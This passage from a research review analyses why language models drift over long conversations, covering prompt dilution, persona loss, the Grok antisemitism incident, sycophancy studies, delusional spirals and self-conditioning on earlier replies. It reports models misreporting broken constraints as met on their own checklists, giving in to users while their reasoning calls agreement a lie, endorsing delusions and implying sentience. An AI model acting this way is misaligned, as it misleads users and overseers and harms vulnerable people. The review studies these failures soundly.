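Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gives a more direct causal test, though only in small models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang fed a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the gap shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, making the text ten times longer reduces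 the gap to about a quarter. Adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution removed or reversed the forgetting, which is good evidence that dilution caused it. Xiang also found raw attention weights misleading, because some tokens attract a lot of weight while passing on little information, which is a problem for the 2024 measurements.

The evidence about behavior is weaker. In multi-turn conversations, a bonus that grew with the length of the text produced a trend toward better instruction following, but a constant bonus of the same average size did just as well. If decay were the main reason for disobedience, the growing bonus should have worked better. Xiang's main measurements also hold the later text fixed, so they omit the system prompt's influence through the model's early replies.

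### What newer models do

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy from conversation length alone. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) states a constraint in an opening turn, adds turns of distracting talk, and tests whether the model still follows the constraint at depths of 3 to 12 turns. DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed at the ceiling, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points by the last turn, and the other models mostly fluctuated around 90–96% without a steady decline. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) report worse results in long simulated conversations, where accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by over 40% with several at once.

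*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of changing requests. Models scored 0.778 when they got the final request in a single message and 0.469 when the user reached it through revisions. In a control with the same number of turns, the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Models scored 0.734 in this control, so the extra turns lowered the score by 0.044 and the changing requests lowered it by another 0.265.

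In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models break constraints because they have forgotten them. Seven models wrote research proposals from a brief with five to eight hard constraints, under a system prompt that told them to stay faithful to the brief. Over six turns, the user either said "Continue." or pressed for more novelty and more components. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation.

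In their last restatement of the constraints, the models were 97.3% accurate on average. Under pressure, their proposals still stretched or broke at least one constraint in 7.9% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the levels are unreliable, though both judges found a similar effect of pressure. Most of the breaches were mild. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the pressured proposals they read, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go. Of the 229 breached constraints that appeared on the models' own closing checklists, the models had marked 223 as met.

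Simple forgetting can't explain this, especially since the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. A weaker version of the attention account is still possible, because a direct question about the constraints draws the model's attention to them. Kruthof notes that the restatements don't measure how much weight the constraints get while the model is writing a proposal.

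The constraints in these studies mostly concern the user's own task, not an operator's policy. Developers train many models to rank system prompts above user messages, so these models may follow operators' rules more consistently. The wording of a rule may also matter, and *Inherited Goal Drift* examined this by comparing weak and strong prompts.

### Does drift settle?

Dongre and colleagues, whose divergence score hovered around a level that differed by model, describe drift with a recurrence:

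D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic pull on the score, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. The score settles at the level D*, where the expected change is zero. To estimate D*, they fit a line, a + b·D(t), to the change from each turn to the next, which gives D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. They interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls high scores back down.

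The fit is weaker evidence for such a force than it looks. If the scores were independent random draws around a fixed average, a high score would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be near −1 without any force. The baseline estimates for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. The data do support the narrower claim that scores stayed within a range over these short conversations.

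The reminder results have a related problem. Rearranging the fitted line gives

D(t+1) − D* = (1 + b) × (D(t) − D*)

apart from noise, so deviations die out only if b is between −2 and 0. With reminders, b for the 8B model was −2.44, which means that each deviation would change sign and grow by a factor of 1.44. It is hard to read the reported fall to 17.6 as a move from one stable level to another. For the 70B model, the estimated level actually rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The direct averages are more convincing. In customer-service conversations where the tested models played the customer, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

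### Reminders and their timing

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that drift did not level off in 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, over 28 messages, half of them the student's. Four judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. One reason the paper suggests for the difference from Dongre and colleagues' result is that a customer-service agent's requests keep bringing the goal back up, whereas nothing the friend said restated the persona.

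The experiment compared several kinds of reminder, each inserted for only one reply. A two-sentence note to remember the persona slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full persona slowed it by 35% to 38%. An instruction written by a second model was the most effective, slowing the decline by 87%. The second model had compared the student's recent behavior with its early behavior and identified what had faded.

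The timing of the reminders mattered less. Reminders on a fixed schedule, after messages 8, 16 and 24, did about as well overall as those triggered by a measured change in behavior, which were no less frequent. The effects also seem to have been short-lived. When reminders repeated the full persona, the score fell by an average of 5.19 points across intervals without a reminder and rose by an average of 0.82 across intervals with one, although the intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline.

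Reminders work better on some models than on others. When Kruthof had models review the brief after turns 2 and 4, the share of pressured runs with a breach fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0%. This would be expected if some models can identify the constraint but follow the user anyway.

### Taking the persona out of the system prompt

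A more drastic experiment removes the system-level text and keeps the conversation. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) describes the accidental failure that led to it. Paul, an always-on assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user as if Paul were somebody else after receiving a series of scheduled "heartbeat" messages, automated prompts to check for things to do. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive messages had weakened the persona. But the failure never appeared in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

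The replay did not include a fault in the deployment software, which had sent the persona only at the start of a session. On every later turn, the model received the whole conversation, including its own replies as Paul, with a general system prompt that lacked the persona. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault deliberately, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third party. None of the 20 control sessions, which included the persona on every turn, failed. All ten sessions with just one heartbeat failed, and fifteen heartbeats had no greater effect. Restoring the persona mid-conversation made the model answer as Paul again in all five cases.

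The model didn't always drop the persona when it was lost from the system prompt. When a rich exchange with a human replaced the heartbeats, the model still answered as Paul in all 20 sessions. The conversation history could keep the model in persona for at least one turn, so the outcome depended on both the prompt and the history. Some failures also didn't show in ordinary conversation. In a follow-up where the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, all ten assistants replied normally, then identified themselves as Claude when asked who they were.

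The experiment shows that a visible transcript can mislead readers about the cause. Anyone reading Paul's chat log would have blamed the heartbeats, as Fraile Navarro did. The experiment covers only one model and one software setup, though, and the general prompt that remained wasn't neutral. It also doesn't show that prompts lose their influence, because in ordinary drift the system prompt stays in the context throughout.

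### When the prompt invites the harm

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's unusually detailed explanation, which the unofficial page *groks instructies* reproduces in full, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added outdated instructions to the bot's input. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8.

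xAI blamed three of the eleven added instructions. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand and reflect a post's "tone, context and language", and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. None of these asks for hate speech. A bot that follows them under a friendly post about football would probably do no harm.

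According to xAI, the instructions led the bot to put consistency with earlier posts in a thread ahead of responding responsibly, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, "including any hate speech". This is a joint effect of S and U, as in the invented replays where the request for agreement did little until the user pushed. It may not explain every reply, since Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some contained Nazi references without any prompting.

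xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines. An ablation is a test with one component removed. After deleting all the added instructions, xAI also tested the system on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. The procedure is sound, but xAI published no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether each of the three lines mattered or only the combination.

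xAI described the root cause as independent of the underlying language model, but its owner, Elon Musk, also blamed the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as writing on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both could be right. The added instructions can explain why the behavior broke out that night, and the model's disposition can explain why instructions to be blunt and match the tone led to praise for Hitler. Giving the same instructions and threads to a different model would test this, but xAI reported no such comparison. Musk had also announced an improved Grok on July 4, so the instructions may not have been the only recent change.

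### Why a working reminder doesn't locate the cause

A reminder that fixes the problem doesn't prove the system prompt was at fault. Just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin, a strong enough instruction can suppress a behavior that came from somewhere else.

xAI provided an example within days. Its next model, Grok 4, sometimes answered a question about its surname with "MechaHitler". As Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation, the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the meme about the earlier incident. Asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI traced these faults to search results and to the model's reasoning, then dealt with them by changing the system prompt, including a new line requiring "independent analysis". If the new line worked, that wouldn't mean the old prompt had produced the surname.

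Readers can make the same mistake with the drift experiments. In the ADHD study, the instruction that slowed drift by 87% contained new information about recent behavior, so restoring the original prompt can't be the only reason it worked. When a reminder fails, the original rule may have had no part in the problem, or the reminder may have been too weak to overcome the user's pressure.

The invented rates at the start of this section show how large the error can be. Suppose that a reminder just before turn 12 to refer medicine questions to a doctor lowers the endorsement rate to 0.05, whether or not the system prompt contains the rule. With the rule in place, the rate falls by 0.55. An operator might conclude that the prompt's weakening influence had raised the rate by that much, although it accounted for only 0.09 of the rise. Without the rule, the reminder lowers the rate slightly more,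 by 0.60, even though there was no rule whose influence could weaken. Operators can detect the mistake by testing the reminder in both conversations.

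## What the user contributes

In the invented replays of the medicine conversation, neutralizing the user's messages lowered the endorsement rate from 0.70 to 0.10, more than any other single edit. The drop could be due to the patient's eleven turns of arguing with the chatbot, their plain frustration, or the subject, since a model may behave differently when users discuss their own health than when they discuss spreadsheets.

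Some users deliberately plan their messages to get a reply that the model would refuse to give if asked outright. The patient, however, keeps disagreeing and complaining out of sincere frustration. Other messages put no pressure on the model but change its behavior through their topic. To separate the effects of pressure and topic, an experimenter could write a version in which the patient reports the same side effects and frustration but accepts the first answer. If the endorsement rate stayed high, the arguing wasn't the main cause.

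### Topics that move a model without pressure

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on topics. The researchers studied activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in the space of these numbers that separates the model's usual assistant manner from role play.

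They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts per character and the same 240 questions each time. A judge model picked out the replies that fully took on the role, and averaging the activations over those replies gave one vector per character. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference:

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the character vectors)

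Projecting a reply's average activation onto v gives its position. The higher the value, the more the model's internal state resembles its default one rather than role play. The direction also affects behavior, since jailbreaks that assign the model a persona produced fewer harmful replies when the researchers pushed activations toward the assistant end.

They then had three other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, regardless of which model was tested or which played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so operator instructions can't explain the difference.

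The user messages that came before the model's largest departures from its default included demands that it reflect on its own nature, requests for a particular literary voice, and painful disclosures. One user wrote "I took a pottery class last month and my hands shook so badly", which put no pressure on the model. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept it near its default.

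Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to predict the position of the reply that followed each message. The embeddings predicted the reply's position well, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but barely predicted the change from the previous reply's position, with an R² of 0.10. They conclude that a reply's position depends most strongly on the latest user message rather than on the model's previous position.

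### Does that make the user the cause?

A user's message depends on the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues point out, so these numbers don't show that users cause drift or that earlier replies hardly matter. If the patient writes "You said yourself it may be wrong for me," the embedding of that message contains information about the model's reply at turn 3, and the regression attributes all of it to the user.

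The same pair of R² values could also arise if conversations stayed on their topics. Suppose every reply in a therapy conversation landed near −2 and every reply in a coding conversation near +2, with random variation from turn to turn. The latest message would predict the position very well because it indicates the topic, but it would predict almost none of the change since the previous reply. The previous reply would predict the position just as well, but the regression didn't include it as a predictor. Topic can't fully explain the values, because positions did move within the therapy conversations. Still, the regression can't separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of everything before it. An experiment could separate them by putting the same user message after several different histories.

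Position on the axis isn't a measure of harm, either. Lu and colleagues tested this by combining 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, then following each of the 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the position of the first reply and the rate of harmful second replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the outcome depended on the character. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

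In this test, a role instruction had moved the model, so the result doesn't measure how often therapy-like conversations that drift the same distance end badly. In a companion app, a low position might only mean that the chatbot is in character, as its operator intended.

### Replaying the same words to an altered model

A more direct test keeps the user's words and changes the model. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping, which stops the position from falling below a floor, τ:

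h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer and ⟨h, v⟩ is its projection onto the axis. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which is about the average projection for ordinary assistant replies. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of general ability.

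They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly, sending the same user messages to the capped models. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and said their family was worried. The original Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped version hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another, the original Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognized signs of serious distress.

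Where the capped model stayed safe, the user's words alone weren't enough to produce the harm. They may still have been necessary, since the original models might have behaved well with a different user. The cap was active from the first turn, so the capped models also had safer early replies in their context. Capping only the last reply and leaving the recorded history unchanged would show how much the model's disposition mattered at that point. The evidence comes from a few chosen cases on open models that were well behind the frontier and didn't use reasoning.

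Users can also move a model back toward its default. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker and kept giving unethical advice. After the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

### Sustained disagreement

Most experiments on sincere pressure involve a user who keeps disagreeing. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) used 500 five-turn conversations with follow-ups built from set persuasive strategies, and recorded when models gave way and how often they reversed their position. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model played a confident, mistaken user who never conceded and read each reply before choosing the next argument. The opening questions assumed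 either a stereotype or a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A conversation ended in "collapse" when the tested model asserted the assumption as a general truth in its own voice.

| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
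| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For false facts, the rates include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model's first reply, before any pressure, did not give the correct position.

The totals can only rise, so they don't by themselves show that continued pressure makes a model more likely to collapse. The collapse rate among the remaining conversations is more informative. On false facts, over successive five-turn stretches, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 20 of the 75 conversations still going after turn 5, then in 8 of 55, 5 of 47 and 7 of 42. That looks more like repeated chances to fail than growing weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, however, from 51 of 100 conversations by turn 5 to 42 of the remaining 49 by turn 10. Falling rates are also hard to interpret, because the conversations that last longest probably involve the facts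 on which the model is hardest to move.

How the user argues has a large effect on whether a model keeps its position. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of false facts within five turns when the user adapted to its replies, but on only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Models weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. But the simulated user chose its tactics after reading the replies, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already weakening. Assigning tactics at random would give a better estimate of their effect.

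Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined an older benchmark in which some objections only asked whether the model was sure, while others also named the answer the user preferred. In tests on small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. A published rate of giving in to "user pressure" therefore depends partly on how the researchers phrased the objection. The patient in the medicine case has a particular answer in mind, so they aren't only asking whether the chatbot is sure.

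*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses pressure meant to be closer to everyday life. Over five turns, a simulated user repeats a request, mentions their own experience or gently pushes back. A judge scores yielding separately from empathy, so a model doesn't lose points for acknowledging that someone is upset. In the medicine case, telling the patient that their frustration is understandable wouldn't be drift, and a test that counted it as drift would overstate the user's effect.

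The share of scenarios in which models yielded ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Everyday rates are probably lower, because the researchers favored scenarios on which one of the models had already failed. They also report that 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, and conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. But four of the five replies come after the first, so evenly spread failures would give 80%, and the planned pressure starts only after the first reply.

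A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first had a much larger effect than these differences between turns. With users following the same plans, it reduced Gemini's rate of yielding from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. Most of the harm from the user's pressure therefore depended on an operator's prompt that allowed it. However, the accuracy prompt also raised the share of scenarios in which Gemini ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this, but Gemini still yielded in 24.9% of scenarios.

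Models can give in to a persistent user even when their written reasoning still contains the correct position. Tang and colleagues checked the reasoning of some of the models and found this in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie, but its reply agreed anyway. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces a reply, but this pattern suggests a disposition to give way rather than a change of mind. Training can alter that disposition. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included data on personal guidance, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

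### Real conversations

Few real users argue for 25 turns without conceding anything. The multi-turn test by Huang and colleagues includes 229 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In each, the first reply was clean and a later one wasn't. The test applies 728 checks for rule violations to these conversations.

Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks and GPT-6-Astra 24.0%, compared with 13.8% and 19.2% on single opening messages. For these two models, the user's messages and ChatGPT's earlier replies together usually weren't enough to produce a violation. The contrast with ChatGPT is partly because the conversations were chosen for its failures. The later turns also affected some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but eleventh on these conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often.

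*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) makes selection easier to correct for. It replays the conversations of 18 people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Each model gets the recorded history up to a user message and writes only the next reply. The original replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 86.2% of cases. GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, did so in 50.3% of cases when rerun. Moore and colleagues had expected a large drop because they had picked harmful conversations. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6%. Comparing that with GPT-4o's 50.3% gives a better estimate of how much the choice of model matters than comparing it with the original 86.2%.

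When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Both the user and the chatbot had written those messages, so the increase isn't an effect of the user alone.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same script of 30 messages, in which a stressed and isolated man slides toward psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem at the third message. Claude Opus 4.1 did so only at the twenty-first, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact timing is uncertain. The script also stayed the same whatever the models replied, so the comparison leaves out any effect their replies would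 have had on a real user.

### Who raised each claim first?

None of these studies counts how many claims the user and the model each introduced, which would be one way to decide who led a conversation into delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real-world use, provides the closest evidence on where the beliefs originated. When assistants risked distorting a user's view of reality, they more often validated beliefs the user already held than invented false information. In the most common pattern, users sought out the distortions and built on them.

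*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* suggests that chatbots also added claims of their own. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, which looks like mirroring. It was also 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient, which goes beyond returning affection. Both figures measure what followed a user's message, so they don't show how often the chatbot expressed romantic interest or implied sentience first.

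Even a full count could mislead. In the excerpts that Lu and colleagues print from the conversation about Qwen's consciousness, Qwen writes early on, as part of a hedge, "I am not just pattern matching." The user later insists, "You're not just pattern matching. I can feel it". Qwen made the claim first, but the user chose the subject and repeated the hedged claim with conviction. Qwen then escalated further by calling the user a pioneer.

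Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, avoid the problem of first mentions by asking how much each delusional message raises the chance of further ones. They studied about 390,000 messages from 19 people. (The sample largely overlaps with those of the two other studies of delusional users' logs, so the three aren't independent evidence.) In simplified form, their model for the chatbot's messages is

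log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where z₁ tracks the user's recent delusional messages and z₂ the chatbot's own. Each such message raises the corresponding z, which then decays exponentially. The user's influence starts strong (β₁ = 5.68) but halves in 0.46 of a chatbot turn. The chatbot's influence on itself starts weaker (β₂ = 1.25) and takes 2.52 turns to halve. Two turns after a single message from each, the user's has a remaining effect of about 0.28 and the chatbot's own about 0.73.

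A matching equation predicts the user's messages, and it fits the logs much worse if it leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. This suggests that the chatbots influenced what users wrote and did not merely echo them. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four pathways, at 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. The user's influence on the chatbot averaged 0.24 log-odds.

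Mehta and colleagues state that this evidence is about timing and does not come from an experiment. A conversation that stays on a delusional topic for twenty turns could produce a run of delusional replies even if none of them affected the next, and the model could attribute that run to the chatbot influencing itself. Separating the effect of a persistent topic from self-influence requires replaying the conversation with different earlier chatbot replies and the same user messages.

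## What the model's own earlier replies contribute

In the invented replays of the medicine conversation, replacing the model's agreeable replies with noncommittal ones lowers the endorsement rate at turn 12 from 0.70 to 0.12. Researchers have run real experiments of this kind on thousands of conversations, but nearly all of these experiments measure whether the model gets a task right, and very few measure harmful conduct.

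### Why a model continues its own record

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text, and later train it to act as an assistant. Most text is consistent. A sloppy report usually stays sloppy, and a character who has agreed with everyone for ten pages will probably agree on the eleventh. A model that has learned to predict such text tends to continue in the style of whatever is already in its context, good or bad. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this is why models that have made mistakes go on to make more.

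They also see a link with in-context learning. The model's own replies appear in much the same format as a developer's sample answers, and nothing marks the bad replies as bad.

A model can also treat the content of an earlier reply as settled. In one conversation from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. With the earlier reply removed, the model wrote correct code. Khraishi and colleagues interpret some of their results on a reading test similarly: models sometimes stayed consistent with their earlier answers instead of rechecking the passage, which was still in the context. In the medicine case, the concession that the medicine may be wrong for the user could become a premise for everything after turn 3.

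These explanations predict somewhat different things. If the model is copying a pattern, the effect should grow with the number of similar replies. If it is relying on an earlier conclusion, a single reply could be enough, and removing the others would do little. Both could happen in the same conversation.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task in which nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

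If a model had the same chance p of getting every turn right, its chance of getting t turns right in a row would be pᵗ. That falls to one half after about

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns, which is 69 turns for a model that is right 99% of the time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an unbroken run fell below half within 15 turns. A constant accuracy could be no higher than about 95% to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate as it went along.

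The decline might come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own errors. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which they chose the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

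Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length also mattered, because smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased.

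Reasoning models did much better. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for correct answers, may weaken their tendency to continue the context. The models may also work out each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't give the same protection, and telling them to recheck the previous total had mixed results.

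Dropping older turns from the context also helped, but it suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total. A companion app that did the same could lose a user's mention of a heart condition at turn 2.

The task is artificial, so the researchers also read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents on more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. They judged what went wrong from the records without rerunning anything, so these estimates are much weaker evidence than the planted errors.

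### What earlier replies cost on average

In the large replay study by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 0.186, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the five models when a user revealed a task piece by piece. The drop was relatively large for database queries and for function calls, in which the model has to request an action in an exact format, and smallest for summaries. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it got the whole task at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least when the task was split up.

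The user's piecemeal messages and the model's premature answers could both contribute to this fall. To measure the effect of the model's replies, Li and colleagues replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), or about a seventh of the loss from splitting the task. This is a net effect, because replacing the replies removes useful work as well as misleading guesses.

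The 1,924 conversations that the benchmark scores as pass or fail show both effects:

| Original result | Conversations | Result changed after neutralization |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 595 | 303 became successes (50.9%) |
| Success | 1,329 | 195 became failures (14.7%) |

The share of successes rose from 69.1% to 74.7%. Both percentages in the last column probably overstate the effect of editing, because some results would also have changed in an unedited replay. The average gain doesn't have this problem if the researchers didn't select conversations by their outcome, because rerunning all the conversations without edits should then produce about as many new failures as new successes.

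The effect also varied widely between models and tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 when its earlier replies were neutralized, while the other four models gained about 0.07 on average. Neutralization raised scores for function calls by 0.223, with gains for all five models, but lowered scores for code by 0.133, with losses for four of the five. An early draft of a program may be useful material for the final version, whereas a function call that the model guessed before it had the details may only mislead it. The study doesn't test this explanation or establish why DeepSeek differed.

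Shorter context can't account for the gain. In 264 conversations that Li and colleagues chose for a length test before seeing its results, short replacements raised scores by 0.069, and replacements as long as the original replies raised them by 0.068. Ordinary variation between runs can't account for the gain either, since neutralization scored 0.358 higher than an unedited replay on 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations. That figure is much larger than 0.027 because the researchers selected conversations in which splitting the task had hurt performance.

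Models often don't need their earlier replies to continue a real conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on logs from WildChat and a similar collection. The researchers replaced each earlier reply with either a placeholder or a one-sentence summary, and GPT-5 judged the new replies. With placeholders, quality fell modestly, and the new replies stayed on topic about as often as with the full history. Summaries often produced better replies than the full history did, partly because models given their full replies tended to repeat them. Removing the user's messages as well made the results much worse.

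One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Others gave enough detail for the model to answer using only the user's messages. In the main experiment, the replies in the history came from the logs, not from the models being tested. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, removing them often made little difference to quality.

Yet the earlier replies sometimes caused trouble. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies as wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. Most often, the model kept to its previous content or format despite a new instruction. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to "reflect" on some code, it wrote another version of the code. On arithmetic problems split over several turns, removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

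### Which earlier replies matter

Li and colleagues edited one reply at a time to test whether, for example, the half-agreement at turn 3 matters more than the reply at turn 11, which an average over whole histories can't show. From 977 conversations in which splitting the task had clearly hurt performance, they selected 237, spread across models and tasks. In each, they replaced a single earlier reply with "Acknowledged." and had the model regenerate its later replies to the recorded user messages. Repeating this for every earlier reply gave 1,440 usable edits.

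In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit raised the final score. Two thirds of those conversations had several replies whose removal helped. With every conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of individual edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse.

Chance improvements can inflate the 63.7%, so it may overstate the share of failures with a decisive bad reply. Each conversation got about six edits, and the researchers compared the result of each edit with a recorded result that was already poor. If every rerun had an independent 10% chance of improving without any edit, about 47% of conversations would still show at least one improvement in six attempts. The control on the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations is more informative because it compares edited conversations with unedited replays. The edited conversations scored 0.085 higher on average. Some single replies do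 matter, but most edits (127) made no difference, while 57 helped and 35 hurt.

The edits that helped weren't concentrated near the end. The number of turns between a reply and the final request had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the reply (−0.005), and replies nearer the start had slightly larger effects. An investigator who looks only at the last few replies before a bad ending could therefore miss the one that mattered. These results seem to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' analysis of delusional chat logs, in which a chatbot message's influence on later ones halved in about two and a half turns. Both findings could be true, because a reply can still affect later ones through the replies in between, long after its direct effect has faded. Editing an early reply and letting the model rewrite the rest measures both the direct and indirect effects.

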